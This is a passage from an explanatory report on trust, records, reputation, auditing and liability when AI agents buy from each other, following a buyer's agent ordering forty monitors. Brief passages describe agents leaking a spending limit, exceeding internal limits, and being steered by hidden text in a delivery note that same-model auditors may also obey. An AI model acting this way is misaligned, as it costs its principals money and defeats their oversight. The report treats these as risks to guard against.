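They can also number their messages and state in each one the last number they received. Suppose the first quote was the supplier's message 6 and the revised quote was message 7. The buyer's order would include the line "last message received: 6", and the supplier would know before accepting it that the new price hadn't arrived. The buyer's software could report a false number, but the supplier would still have the chance to refuse the order or send the quote again.

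Comparisons with the supplier won't reveal that the buyer's agent sent the $20,000 ceiling to a stranger. To detect that, the buyer needs a record of everything its agent sends. Yue Zhao and colleagues recommend passing important actions through a gateway that the agent doesn't control and that keeps its own log. The gateway can detect misconduct by the agent, but another firm would still have to trust whoever runs it.

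### Exchanging receipts fairly

Receipts also create a problem, because one firm has to sign first. Suppose the buyer sends a signed order and expects a signed acceptance. The supplier then has the buyer's commitment but hasn't made one itself. It can wait a day to see whether the price of monitors rises, then accept the order or claim it never arrived. If the supplier signs first, the buyer has the same advantage.

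*Formalizing Cost Fairness for Two-Party Exchange Protocols using Game Theory* (2022) cites earlier proofs that two parties who don't trust each other can't guarantee a fair exchange without a trusted third party. Roughly, the argument is that the party sending the last message receives nothing afterwards, so it must already have the other side's receipt and could choose not to send that message. For the exchange to be fair even then, the other side must already have its receipt too, which makes the last message unnecessary. The same argument removes the message before it, and so on until no messages are left.

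The firms could send everything through a third party, such as a marketplace, which would wait until it had both documents and then pass them on. *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* (2024) calls this foolproof but extremely costly, because the third party takes part in every exchange. The usual workaround is optimistic fair exchange, in which it steps in only when something goes wrong. *Towards Fairness of Cryptocurrency Payments* (2016) credits the idea to Asokan and colleagues. It relies on a special kind of encryption that lets the recipient confirm that a sealed document is the right one, although only the marketplace can open it. One version takes four messages:

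1. The buyer sends its signed order, sealed.
2. The supplier checks the seal and sends its signed acceptance, also sealed.
3. The buyer sends the order unsealed.
4. The supplier sends the acceptance unsealed.

If the supplier doesn't answer the first message, the buyer asks the marketplace to cancel, and the marketplace then refuses to open either document. If the buyer stops after the second message, the supplier gives the marketplace the sealed order and its own acceptance. The marketplace opens the order for the supplier and passes the acceptance to the buyer, unless the buyer has already cancelled. If the supplier stops after the third message, the buyer can have the marketplace open the acceptance in the same way.

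When both firms are honest, the marketplace does nothing, but the firms still have to exchange extra messages. *Your Trust, Your Terms* (2024) cites a proof that any such protocol needs at least three messages when messages may take arbitrarily long. The firms also need a marketplace that is reachable and won't side with one of them. The method works only for things the marketplace can hand over itself, such as a sealed acceptance it can open, and not for goods like forty monitors.

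For many receipts, a default rule in the contract is enough. For example, the buyer and the supplier could agree that a revised quote takes effect only when the buyer signs a receipt for it. If the buyer refused to sign, the supplier would lose only the higher price, and it could decline the order.

### Showing a record without exposing the rest

To settle the price dispute, the buyer has to show someone its records. These may also contain prompts, customer data and rival suppliers' prices, though most readers need only a small part of the records.

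| Reader | What it needs | What the buyer can hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The order, the hash of the quote, the numbers of the messages received | The $20,000 ceiling, the prompts, rival quotes |
| Payment firm | The approved amount, the payee, the order's hash | The negotiation |
| Auditor checking whether the agent chose the cheapest approved supplier | All the quotes, the selection rule, the final choice | Staff names, the delivery address, most of the prompts |

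Hashes let a firm commit to a record without showing it, but short values are easy to recover from their hashes. If the buyer shares the hash of its spending limit, the supplier can hash every whole-dollar amount up to $100,000 in under a second and see which one matches. The buyer should attach a long random number to each value before hashing it, and reveal that number only to those who may see the value.

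Encryption can let a firm disclose a record one event at a time. Agent Flight Recorder uses a master key to derive a key for each group of events, then uses each group's key to derive a separate key for every event in it. An auditor who needs three events out of a thousand gets three keys. The auditor checks that each decrypted event matches the hash in its log entry, then uses a Merkle proof to link that entry to the group's hash on the blockchain. Each key decrypts a whole event, so a buyer that wants to disclose a price without a customer's address has to log them in separate events. If a court orders the buyer to hand over a group's key, that key will decrypt every event in the group.

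An auditor who sees only three events can't tell whether a fourth would change their conclusion. Li and Xia therefore want each extract to include its intended recipient, its purpose, which fields the firm left out or altered, and when permission to use it ends. The auditor can then ask for a missing field or refuse to reach a conclusion without it. This doesn't address how independent the auditor is of the buyer.

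Sello receipts are encrypted, but each one publicly shows which service signed it, so a rival could count a supplier's receipts and estimate how much business it does with agents. People search for receipts using a hash of the buyer's token, so anyone who has seen the token can look up all the receipts linked to it. Using a new token for each purchase limits this lookup to a single order.

Permanent records can also conflict with a duty to delete personal data. A firm can't remove an entry from a public log, but it can make an encrypted entry unreadable by destroying the key. In Agent Flight Recorder, deleting the key for one event isn't enough, because the firm can derive that key again from the group's key. The firm must also destroy or replace the group's key, after re-encrypting any other events it still needs. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this satisfies European privacy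 law. Compliance may depend on how easily someone could still link the remaining data to a person.

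## Deciding whether to deal with an unknown agent

Receipts and shared logs help the buyer after a purchase goes wrong, but the buyer first has to decide whether to buy. Suppose an approved supplier sells the monitors for $450 each, and the buyer's agent finds a newcomer that offers them for $420. The buyer has no contract with the newcomer and has never traded with it. Credential checks can confirm which company the newcomer's sales agent represents, but not whether that company delivers what it sells.

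The buyer can refuse the offer or deal within tight limits, for example by ordering one monitor first or paying only on delivery. To commit the full $16,800 straight away, it needs some reason to expect the newcomer to act honestly, such as the newcomer's reputation, a deposit that the newcomer would lose by cheating, or a third party's assurance.

Refusing has a price too. The newcomer would save the buyer $1,200, but if it took the money and sent nothing, the buyer would lose $16,800. If *p* is the chance of that happening, the offer is worth taking only when

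(1 − *p*) × $1,200 > *p* × $16,800,

which means that *p* must be below 1,200 ÷ 18,000, or about 6.7%. A trial order for one monitor puts only $420 at risk, though the buyer then has to wait for it to arrive.

Another buyer could reach a different figure from the same facts. Tomašev and colleagues define reputation as an agent's public, verifiable history, and trust as a private threshold that each delegator sets for the task. A buyer that would have to close an office if the monitors came late should demand more than 93.3% confidence, even with the same history. Tomašev and colleagues would place little-trusted agents under value caps and human oversight, and relax these limits as the agents' reputations grow.

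### A public register of agents

Ethereum's *ERC-8004* is a draft standard for publishing agents' identities and track records on a blockchain, where any firm can look them up. According to Singh (2026), in *What is ERC-8004?*, a guide from the blockchain company Alchemy, people from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed it in August 2025. It has three registries:

- *Identity* gives each agent a numbered token that links to a file describing its services. The owner can sell or transfer the token.
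- *Reputation* stores feedback. Each review contains a number, up to two tags saying what the number measures, and an optional link to more detail.
- *Validation* is for independent checks of an agent's work. The agent names a validator, which might rerun the task with its own money at stake, or check a proof or a statement from protected hardware.

The check is meant to be stricter as the value at risk rises, so reviews might be enough for ordering a pizza but not for a medical diagnosis. An early draft required an agent to authorise each reviewer, which would have let it shut out customers it expected to complain. The version now in use lets anyone except the agent's owner and operators post a review, including people who have never dealt with the agent.

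Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and review on three blockchains from the launch in late January to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
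| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviews with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as possibly coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Typical cost of posting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Only about 7% of the 173,473 registered agents declare a service in a valid file, and some of those services may not work. On Ethereum, 53% of agents have no link to a file, and 446 bulk transactions created almost half of them. Many are probably reserved names, so they aren't evidence of fraud, but the number of registrations is a poor guide to how many agents a buyer could deal with. Of the agents with a usable description, 67% advertise trading or financial services. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara that also found many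 registrations and little activity. One critic in the discussion thread for *ERC-8004* called it "fundamentally a registry for service endpoints".

The reviews have no common scale. Some reviewers use 0 to 5 and others 0 to 100, sometimes under the same tag. On Base, 730 reviews record revenue, with some values in the thousands. An average across such reviews has no clear meaning, and a buyer can't fix this by choosing a single tag if reviewers use that tag differently.

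Averages are also easy to move. Suppose an agent has nine ratings with an average of 80 and wants to reach 90. The registry sets practically no upper limit on a rating, so one rating of 180 is enough:

(9 × 80 + 180) ÷ 10 = 90.

If the buyer's software counts every rating above 100 as 100, the agent needs nine perfect ratings to reach 90, which would cost about 2.4 cents on Base. Most agents have so few ratings that they need fewer perfect ones. On each blockchain, the median agent could reach 90 with just one. A rival can lower a score just as cheaply. The most-reviewed agent has 1,552 reviews with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

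Xiong and colleagues looked for manipulation by tracing which account first sent money to each reviewer's account. When many reviewers share a source, they may be one person using many accounts, which is called a Sybil attack. The method can produce false alarms, because one account can also fund unrelated people. But the largest groups reviewed many agents one after another and reused the same scores and tags, which looks more like software than independent customers. Among agents that also had other reviews, the flagged reviews raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

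Xiong and colleagues did not show that anyone lost money because of a false score. The sums were small, with agents on Base receiving a median of $0.70 in traceable payments. The standard is also designed for firms to choose which reviewers to count and for other services to rate those reviewers. It doesn't present the raw average as a measure of trust. However, the rating services had not emerged when Xiong and colleagues wrote. A buyer could count only reviewers it already knows, but few of them are likely to have dealt with a little-known new agent.

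The Validation Registry, the part of the standard meant for expensive orders, wasn't running on any of the three blockchains during the study. In September, Singh reported that its developers had withdrawn it for rework, while the other two registries were running on more than twenty networks.

Xiong and colleagues recommend setting a fixed scale for each tag, replacing the average with a median or similar measure, limiting each reviewer's influence and requiring evidence of a real transaction. They haven't tested these changes. A median would stop one extreme rating from deciding the score, but someone who posts more fake reviews than there are real ones could still control it.

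### Scores that outsiders can recompute

A buyer that uses a score also depends on whoever calculates it. *RepuLink* (2026) links each score to a record of the computation that produced it, so others can audit the result.

Kroehl (2026), in *Trust Without Trusting*, applies a similar idea to groups such as marketplaces, whose members may not trust whoever runs them. His protocol tests whether enough independent firms rely on the group's rules. It gives a positive result only if all five of these conditions hold:

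1. At least 31 days have passed since publication, without a valid veto.
2. At least 101 qualified firms take part.
3. They form at least four independent clusters.
4. No firm has more than 10% of the voting weight.
5. No cluster has more than 33%.

The software works out the clusters from who endorses whom. A hundred fake firms that all endorse one another would count as one cluster, so they would fail the test. The data are public, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

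The registry run by Kroehl's company, MolTrust, computes each agent's trust score, and only firms above a minimum score count towards the five conditions. An outsider can therefore repeat the final calculation but has to take the scores from the registry. Repeating the calculation also doesn't expose false data, such as a signed record of a sale that never happened.

MolTrust's registry has been running since March 2026, but it holds only dozens of agents, and nobody has tested it under serious attack. The five-condition test works only as a demonstration so far. The registry ties violations to the operator, so a firm can't clear its record by registering its agent again.

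### Old weaknesses of reputation

Most of the problems with agents' reputations also affect human sellers, but software makes some of them easier to exploit. The next table shows how the main problems apply to the newcomer.

| Weakness | How the newcomer could use or suffer from it | Reply | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh identities | It cheats, then returns under a new name | Tie the record to the company and its owners | The owners can use a front company |
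| Bought ratings | It pays for fifty good reviews | Count only reviews with proof of payment, and give large payments more weight | It can place orders with itself |
| One large betrayal | It delivers cheap keyboards honestly, then keeps $16,800 | Limit each order according to the size of earlier ones | It can wait for a large enough order |
| Advantage to incumbents | Buyers prefer a rival with 500 reviews | Place trial orders, and accept deposits or outside credentials | It still pays more than the rival to prove itself |

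Proof of payment makes fake reviews more expensive, but perhaps not by much. If the newcomer buys $10,000 of monitors from itself through another company, it gets the money back and pays only fees and possibly tax. The buyer can make this harder by counting how many independent, identified firms have paid the newcomer instead of counting payments.

A limit based on past orders mainly delays cheating. Suppose the buyer starts at $500 and allows each order to be up to twice as large as the last good one. The newcomer then has to complete six orders, worth up to $31,500, before it can take an order for $16,800. But it profits from those six orders, so having to complete them doesn't make cheating a bad deal. The future trade it would lose matters more. If it earns $800 an order and expects ten more orders, cheating for a gain of $5,000 costs it $8,000 in future profit. This protection disappears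 if the newcomer is about to close down.

Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can also build a good record by accepting only easy tasks. They suggest replacing a single score with separate signed credentials for particular skills. A buyer could then look for evidence that the newcomer has delivered office equipment on time, instead of relying on a general score earned by answering questions. A single score also tends to favour whoever is already ahead, and Singh reports that concern about monopoly is one reason ERC-8004 has no official score.

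An agent's reputation can also be out of date. An ERC-8004 identity can be transferred to a new owner with its reviews, so the buyer should check when it was last transferred. An update to the agent's model may suddenly change its behaviour, even under the same owner. The buyer should give less weight to reviews from before a transfer or update.

Some defences make other weaknesses worse. Strict limits on newcomers discourage cheats from starting again under new names, but they also protect incumbents. Tomašev and colleagues suggest cancelling an agent's permissions automatically when its reputation suddenly drops. This could stop a compromised agent quickly, but if the reputation is an average that anyone can lower for a few cents, a rival could use the rule to shut down an honest supplier.

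### How large a deposit must be

A deposit can deter cheating even when the newcomer has no history. Suppose it could gain $5,000 by sending refurbished monitors as new, which would save it $125 on each of the forty. It keeps this gain even if the buyer finds out, which happens a quarter of the time. If the newcomer then forfeits a deposit of *D*, its average gain from cheating is

$5,000 − 0.25 × *D*.

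Cheating loses money on average only if

*D* > $5,000 ÷ 0.25 = $20,000.

The deposit has to be four times the $5,000 gain because the buyer catches cheating only one time in four. If the newcomer also had to return the $5,000 when caught, a deposit above $15,000 would be enough. If the buyer caught half of all cheating, the original $20,000 deposit would fall to $10,000.

The deposit also has to be reserved for this order. If the newcomer uses the same $20,000 to reassure ten buyers at once, it can cheat all of them for $50,000 and lose no more than $20,000.

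An honest newcomer pays for the arrangement too. At 8% interest, tying up $20,000 for thirty days costs about $130. A 1% chance of being wrongly found guilty would add an expected $200. Together these costs come to more than a quarter of the $1,200 discount. A small firm also may not have $20,000 to spare.

Better inspection is often cheaper than a larger deposit. Suppose an inspector opens five of the forty boxes at random and can always recognise a refurbished monitor. The inspector has about a 78% chance of finding at least one if ten of the monitors are refurbished, and is certain to find one if all forty are. The newcomer can gain $5,000 only by swapping all forty, so a deposit slightly above $5,000 is now enough to remove the incentive to cheat. Swapping fewer monitors lowers the chance of discovery, but it lowers the gain by a larger proportion.

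### Who decides that somebody cheated

Before the newcomer loses its deposit, somebody has to decide that it cheated. If the buyer decides and also receives the money, it can collect $20,000 by making a false complaint. If the newcomer decides, it can deny cheating and keep the deposit. ERC-8004 leaves penalties to each validation service, so the two firms would have to agree on a judge beforehand.

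Software can check some facts. A program on a blockchain could hold the deposit and release it to the buyer if no delivery receipt arrives by Friday. But if the carrier's system wrongly reports a delivery, the program will accept the report. Allen and colleagues explain that an oracle, the component that brings outside data to such a program, can ensure that the data came from a particular source but not that the source is right.

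Judging quality is harder. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that a blockchain can't determine by itself whether a model's reasoning is correct. A validator can check a calculation by rerunning it, but a person has to open the boxes to check a delivery of monitors. Both firms should accept the inspector in advance and pay a fee that doesn't depend on the verdict. They should also agree on what counts as cheating, because a new monitor's stand may get scratched in transit.

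Someone also has to judge the reviewers. Xiong and colleagues suggest that reviewers could put down a deposit and lose it if a review is successfully disputed. This would make fake reviews more expensive, but it might also deter honest customers from criticising a supplier that disputes every complaint.

### What a certificate or audit covers

A newcomer may offer a certificate instead of a history. Some certification standards, such as AIUC-1, are specifically for AI agents. Ethereum's *ERC-8126*, a proposed companion to ERC-8004, would combine five kinds of check on an agent into a risk score from 0 to 100. Whatever the scheme, the buyer should find out which agent, model version and tools the assessor examined, and when. A certificate for the newcomer's customer-service agent would be poor evidence about the agent that negotiates its sales. Nor does a security test show that the company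 ships its goods.

The buyer also needs to know how independent the assessor was. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades an audit on three scales, each from 0 to 3.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor runs on | What evidence it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model, tools and hosting as the agent | The agent's own account |
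| 1 | Another team in the same firm | A different version of the model, with some shared tools or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate firm, paid by the audited firm | A different vendor's model and different tools | Signed records in a log with outside witnesses |
| 3 | An outside body that appoints and pays the auditor and can enforce access | No shared AI components, and fixed checks that outsiders can repeat | Records produced in attested hardware |

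The overall grade is the lowest of the three. Even if a regulator appoints the auditor, the audit gets 0 if the auditor uses the newcomer's model and believes the agent's account. If either side won't disclose which model it uses, the second grade can't exceed 1. Ghanem and Al-Bander also require a named person to sign the opinion, even if AI did most of the work. They note that ISO/IEC 42006, the international standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, covers only the first column.

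They illustrate the grades with an agent that checks purchase orders against invoices and delivery records, and calculate how many of its missed errors an audit would find and report. Suppose the firm's internal audit team uses a second agent from the same model family and relies on the provider's logs. They assume that the second agent catches only 9.9% of what the first one missed, and that the team reports 60% of what it finds. The result is

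0.099 × 0.6 ≈ 5.9%.

This applies to faults that appear in the logs, such as a duplicate invoice. The audit would miss every case in which someone had rewritten the logs.

Hiring an outside firm that uses the same model family and tamper-evident records raises the worst result across four kinds of fault to only 8.9%. Keeping the internal team but giving it different models, fixed checks and attested records raises it to 51.6%. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated these percentages from values they chose and didn't measure any real audits. With other plausible values, the 5.9% could be anywhere from 2.0% to 15.7%. But the comparison still gives the buyer a reason to consider more than who the auditor is.

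The overall grade can also mislead. The internal team with better technology gets an overall grade of only 1, yet it does better in the calculation than an audit with 2 on every scale, which finds 45.8% in the worst case. So the buyer should ask for all three grades.

An auditor can give a high grade without having seen everything. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that checked its own monitoring records and found 82 addresses where it might have read only part of the page, usually because its software stopped at a size limit. They want each important record to state whether the reading finished, what it covered and what it left out. An audit of 200 of the newcomer's orders would mean little if the newcomer had chosen them.

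### Why more auditors may not help

An auditor that uses the same model as the agent can miss the same problems, like the second model that reviewed orders in an earlier example. If hidden text in a delivery note causes the newcomer's agent to ignore a missing box, it may do the same to an auditing agent built on that model. Models also tend to favour text that resembles their own, so such an auditor may rate the agent's explanation too highly.

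Suppose two auditors each miss 10% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same fault 1% of the time. If the mistakes have a correlation of ρ, the figure is

0.01 + ρ × 0.09.

With a correlation of 0.44, about 5% of faults get past both auditors. The second auditor then catches only half of the faults the first one missed, instead of nine-tenths.

Adding more auditors soon stops helping. For *n* auditors with the same correlation between each pair, the equivalent number of independent auditors is

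*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ).

In an earlier study that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, nine AI judges from seven model families had a correlation of 0.44 and provided about as much information as two independent votes. If auditors were equally correlated, no number of them would be equivalent to more than 2.3 independent ones. The judges were scoring text, so the figure for audits may be different, but the result suggests that buying models from several vendors helps less than the number of vendors implies.

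Even auditors with nothing in common can miss the same difficult cases. Knight and Leveson tested 27 independently written versions of a program and found that multiple versions failed on the same input far more often than chance would predict.

The buyer can check many parts of a purchase with ordinary software rather than a language model. The software can compare the order, the invoice and the delivery record, and flag a duplicate invoice or a missing monitor however persuasive the accompanying text is. Someone other than the newcomer still has to count the monitors.

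## Agreeing terms and liability in advance

If an inspector counts 38 of the 40 monitors ordered, the buyer and the supplier must still settle who pays for the missing two. The supplier may argue that it delivered the order when it handed 40 boxes to the carrier, while the buyer may count only the boxes its own staff signed for. Better records won't help if the firms agree on what happened but disagree about what "delivered" means.

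"Authorised" causes the same trouble. In an earlier example, the buyer's finance department cut the spending limit on Wednesday, but the agent used a token from Tuesday to place an $18,000 order on Thursday. Finance would call that order unauthorised, but the supplier would disagree because it found a valid token. Before the first order, the firms need to agree what the word means, whose record prevails, who pays for a loss and who decides a dispute.

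### When an agent's deal binds its principal

For about 25 years, US law has allowed software to make contracts. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. Under UETA, two programs can form a contract even if nobody at either firm reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because software made it, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the party the contract binds.

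The supplier therefore has to show that the order was the buyer's act. UETA allows any evidence of this, including evidence of how well a security procedure works, so a signed token and a record of the identity checks would both help.

Liability is harder to settle when the agent exceeds a limit that the supplier couldn't see. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of US case law that judges often consult, treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction in unexpected ways. On that view, a buyer whose agent ignores an internal limit of $10,000 and spends $18,000 probably still owes the full amount.

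Contract law makes an exception for some mistakes that the other side knew about or should have noticed. If the supplier's agent offered the monitors at $4.50 instead of $450, the supplier could probably get out of the deal. But if the buyer's agent accepted the price in two seconds, it isn't obvious who should have noticed. The law firm Shumaker expects courts to face this problem under statutes that depend on what a person "knows" or "intends".

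In an August 2026 opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), Judge Smith noted that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for AI agents. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable in 2024 for its chatbot's wrong account of a refund policy, but that case concerned a misled customer, not a bargain between two agents.

An agent can also agree to a valid deal that is bad for the party it represents. Salesforce, which sells business software, describes a test by its own researchers in which a customer's agent tried to return ill-fitting shoes. Under the resulting deal, the customer kept the shoes, still owed the shop a 25% restocking fee and would consider buying another pair. A court won't normally undo a contract between businesses just because one side did badly, so a firm that wants a way out has to write one into the agreement.

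### Terms for the monitor purchase

The buyer and the supplier could cover most of these problems in a two-page agreement. The next table lists possible terms in plain words, which a lawyer would still need to adapt to the applicable law.

| Subject | Draft term | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised | An order binds the buyer if its token was valid and covered the goods and price when the order reached the supplier. | The buyer relies on a limit that the supplier couldn't see. |
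| Delivered | The supplier has delivered when a person at the buyer's address has counted the boxes and signed for them. | The buyer pays for boxes that the carrier lost. |
| Records | The quote whose hash is in the order sets the price. A receipt signed by the other firm outweighs a firm's own log. | Two honest logs show different prices, and neither prevails. |
| Approval | A person at the buyer approves any order that takes the week's total above $20,000. | A faulty agent splits one large order into many small ones. |
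| Cancellation | The supplier holds the goods for two working days, and the buyer may cancel free of charge in that time. | A mistake becomes final before anyone has read the order. |
| Changes | Each firm gives ten days' notice before changing its agent's model, tools or instructions. Urgent security fixes need notice within a day. | A firm relies on tests of an agent that no longer exists. |
| Joint tests | The two agents complete twenty test orders before the first real one and after each notified change. | The agents read dates or units differently. |
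| Subcontractors | A firm that uses others to handle orders obtains the same promises from them and answers for their failures. | The supplier blames a company with which the buyer has no contract. |
| Evidence | Each firm keeps quotes, orders, receipts and logs for four years. If a firm can't produce one, the arbitrator may assume that it would have helped the other side. | A firm deletes the record that would have decided the case. |
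| Incidents | A firm that suspects a stolen key or a manipulated agent phones the other within four hours. | The other firm keeps accepting a thief's orders. |
| Loss | The firm whose system caused a loss pays for it, up to $50,000 a year. If nobody can establish the cause, the firms share the loss equally. | An unexplained fault leads to a lawsuit that costs more than the monitors. |
| Disputes | One named arbitrator decides under the law of one named state, and both firms produce their records. | The firms spend months arguing about where to argue. |

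The four years match the usual US time limit for suing over a sale of goods. A firm that deals with consumers or personal data may have to keep some records longer and delete others sooner.

Suppose both firms promise to compare every order with the quote, and a transmission fault turns 40 monitors into 400. If the buyer did its part of the check, and the supplier skipped a comparison that would have caught the change, UETA lets the buyer avoid the altered order. The contract should therefore describe the hash comparison as an agreed procedure for detecting errors.

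Each firm's promises also have to be consistent with the terms it gets from others in the chain. The buyer can't give the supplier ten days' notice of a new model if its lab gives only two, so it should read the lab's terms before signing with the supplier. It may be able to keep its agent on one version of the model. Otherwise, it should promise the supplier less notice.

Limits on liability leave a similar gap. Suppose a router changes the payee and $18,000 goes to a thief. The buyer still owes the supplier $18,000, but the router's standard terms limit its liability to the past year's fees, which came to $600. The buyer has to bear

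$18,000 − $600 = $17,400,

even if it can prove that the router was at fault.

### Whether the user's permission is enough

An agent's principal can permit it to shop at an online store, but the store's owner may object. Amazon's suit against the AI company Perplexity is the main test case for such disputes.

Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional AI assistant. When a user asks for a product, the assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for using the site. Amazon had told Perplexity that its agents were not allowed in Amazon's store. Perplexity chose not to send the identifying text that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

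In March 2026, a district court temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon's store. The court found that Perplexity probably had permission from customers, but not from Amazon, to enter the customers' accounts. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explained that, on this reasoning, an agent that ignores a website's ban may break the law even when it has the user's permission.

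On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban. Perplexity's servers never connected to Amazon's, so the court held that the user, not Perplexity, had probably accessed the store, using the assistant as a tool. The court therefore didn't have to decide whether the user's permission was enough. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could turn ordinary users into criminals.

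The court left other claims open, including tort claims, which cover harm outside a contract. It added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises companies that make agents to avoid connecting their own servers directly to other firms' sites, because the ruling depended on how Comet worked.

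The ruling may move the risk to the user. In comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue its customers. He sees drawbacks either way, because if website terms can ban agents, people may break contracts they never read, but if the terms can't, a site loses a way to keep out software it has clearly refused.

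Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court left it in place on 10 September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Amazon then turned to contract law. In an amended complaint of 21 September, it accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon had also just blocked Muse, an assistant from Meta, and told customers that unauthorised agents violate the conditions the customers had accepted.

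At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). In the latest ruling, the judge dismissed parts of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 1 December 2026). No court has finally decided whether the user's permission is enough.

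A catalogue firm that offers a tool for agents has presumably agreed to let agents use it, but a supplier's ordinary web shop may have terms that forbid them. To avoid doubt about whether an agent is allowed in the monitor purchase, the contract should state that the buyer may order through one, and the agent should identify itself.

### What EU law requires of suppliers

Article 25 of the EU's AI Act makes written agreements compulsory for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider of the system must have one with each firm that supplies an AI system, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Firms that publish tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model.

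An agent that buys monitors isn't high-risk. If the buyer adapted it to rank job applicants, it would become high-risk, and the buyer would take on the provider's duties under Article 25. The original provider would have to cooperate, unless it had clearly stated that its system must not be made high-risk.

A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. A firm that signs a three-year contract today should still include these duties.

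The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and lets an injured person claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence. The maker of a defective component can be liable too, and neither company can exclude this liability by contract. If a defective model causes an agent that controls the heating in a private home to start a fire, the householder could claim from the agent's manufacturer, and possibly from the lab that made the model.

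The directive wouldn't help the monitor buyer. Only people, not companies, can claim under it, and it covers neither damage to property used exclusively for work nor purely financial losses such as an overpriced order. The buyer's protection against those losses still depends mainly on its contracts.

### The Legal Context Protocol

Two agents that meet for the first time have no negotiated contract. On 24 June 2026, the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a private dispute resolution provider, and the technology company Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol for such cases. The AAA's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* argues that agents can already make payments and prove their authority, but lack a reliable record of what they agreed, on what terms and under which law.

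The protocol lets software find a firm's legal terms and verify them, along with the other side's consent and the procedure for disputes. Biometric Update reports that any organisation with a web server can use it, without a blockchain or an intermediary, and that its licence allows free use. The Legal Context Protocol website describes levels of adoption, the highest of which can connect a deal to escrow and dispute resolution. It also compares the protocol with existing ones such as AP2, whose signed mandates cover checkout and payment but not how the firms will enforce their terms or settle a dispute.

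In the monitor purchase, the supplier could publish terms that name an arbitrator and a state's law, and the buyer's software could keep proof of the version it accepted. That proof wouldn't show that accepting the terms was wise. Reid and colleagues name law among the fields where agents struggle most, because checking the work takes a qualified practitioner. The buyer's lawyer should approve a set of terms once, so that ordinary software can compare the hash of the supplier's terms with the hash of the approved set and send any terms that don't match to a person.

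Support for the protocol is easier to find than evidence that anyone has used it. Besides the two founders, Biometric Update lists 17 coalition members, including Google, IBM and the retailer Wayfair, but it mentions no purchase made or dispute decided under the protocol. The AAA cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that AI agents will handle 90% of purchases between businesses by 2028. For comparison, Realtid's *AI-agenter som shoppar blir vanligare* cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that agents account for 0.4% of the world's e-commerce transactions today. The AAA earns money from arbitration, so the buyer should compare its services with others before naming it in a contract.

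Even when software can read a contract's terms, disputes over them aren't decided at software's speed. The AAA launched an "AI Arbitrator" for construction disputes in 2025. According to the National Law Review, it summarises evidence, identifies claims and assists with legal analysis, but human arbitrators still make the final decision. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how much automation federal arbitration law permits.

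In a chain of six firms, the contracts can also send disputes to different forums. If the supplier's contract names an arbitrator in Ohio and the router's names a court in California, the buyer may have to argue the same facts twice. It could lose both times, because the arbitrator might blame the router while the court blames the supplier. The buyer should ask every firm to accept the same forum and to let it hear related disputes together.

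### What insurers and payment firms cover

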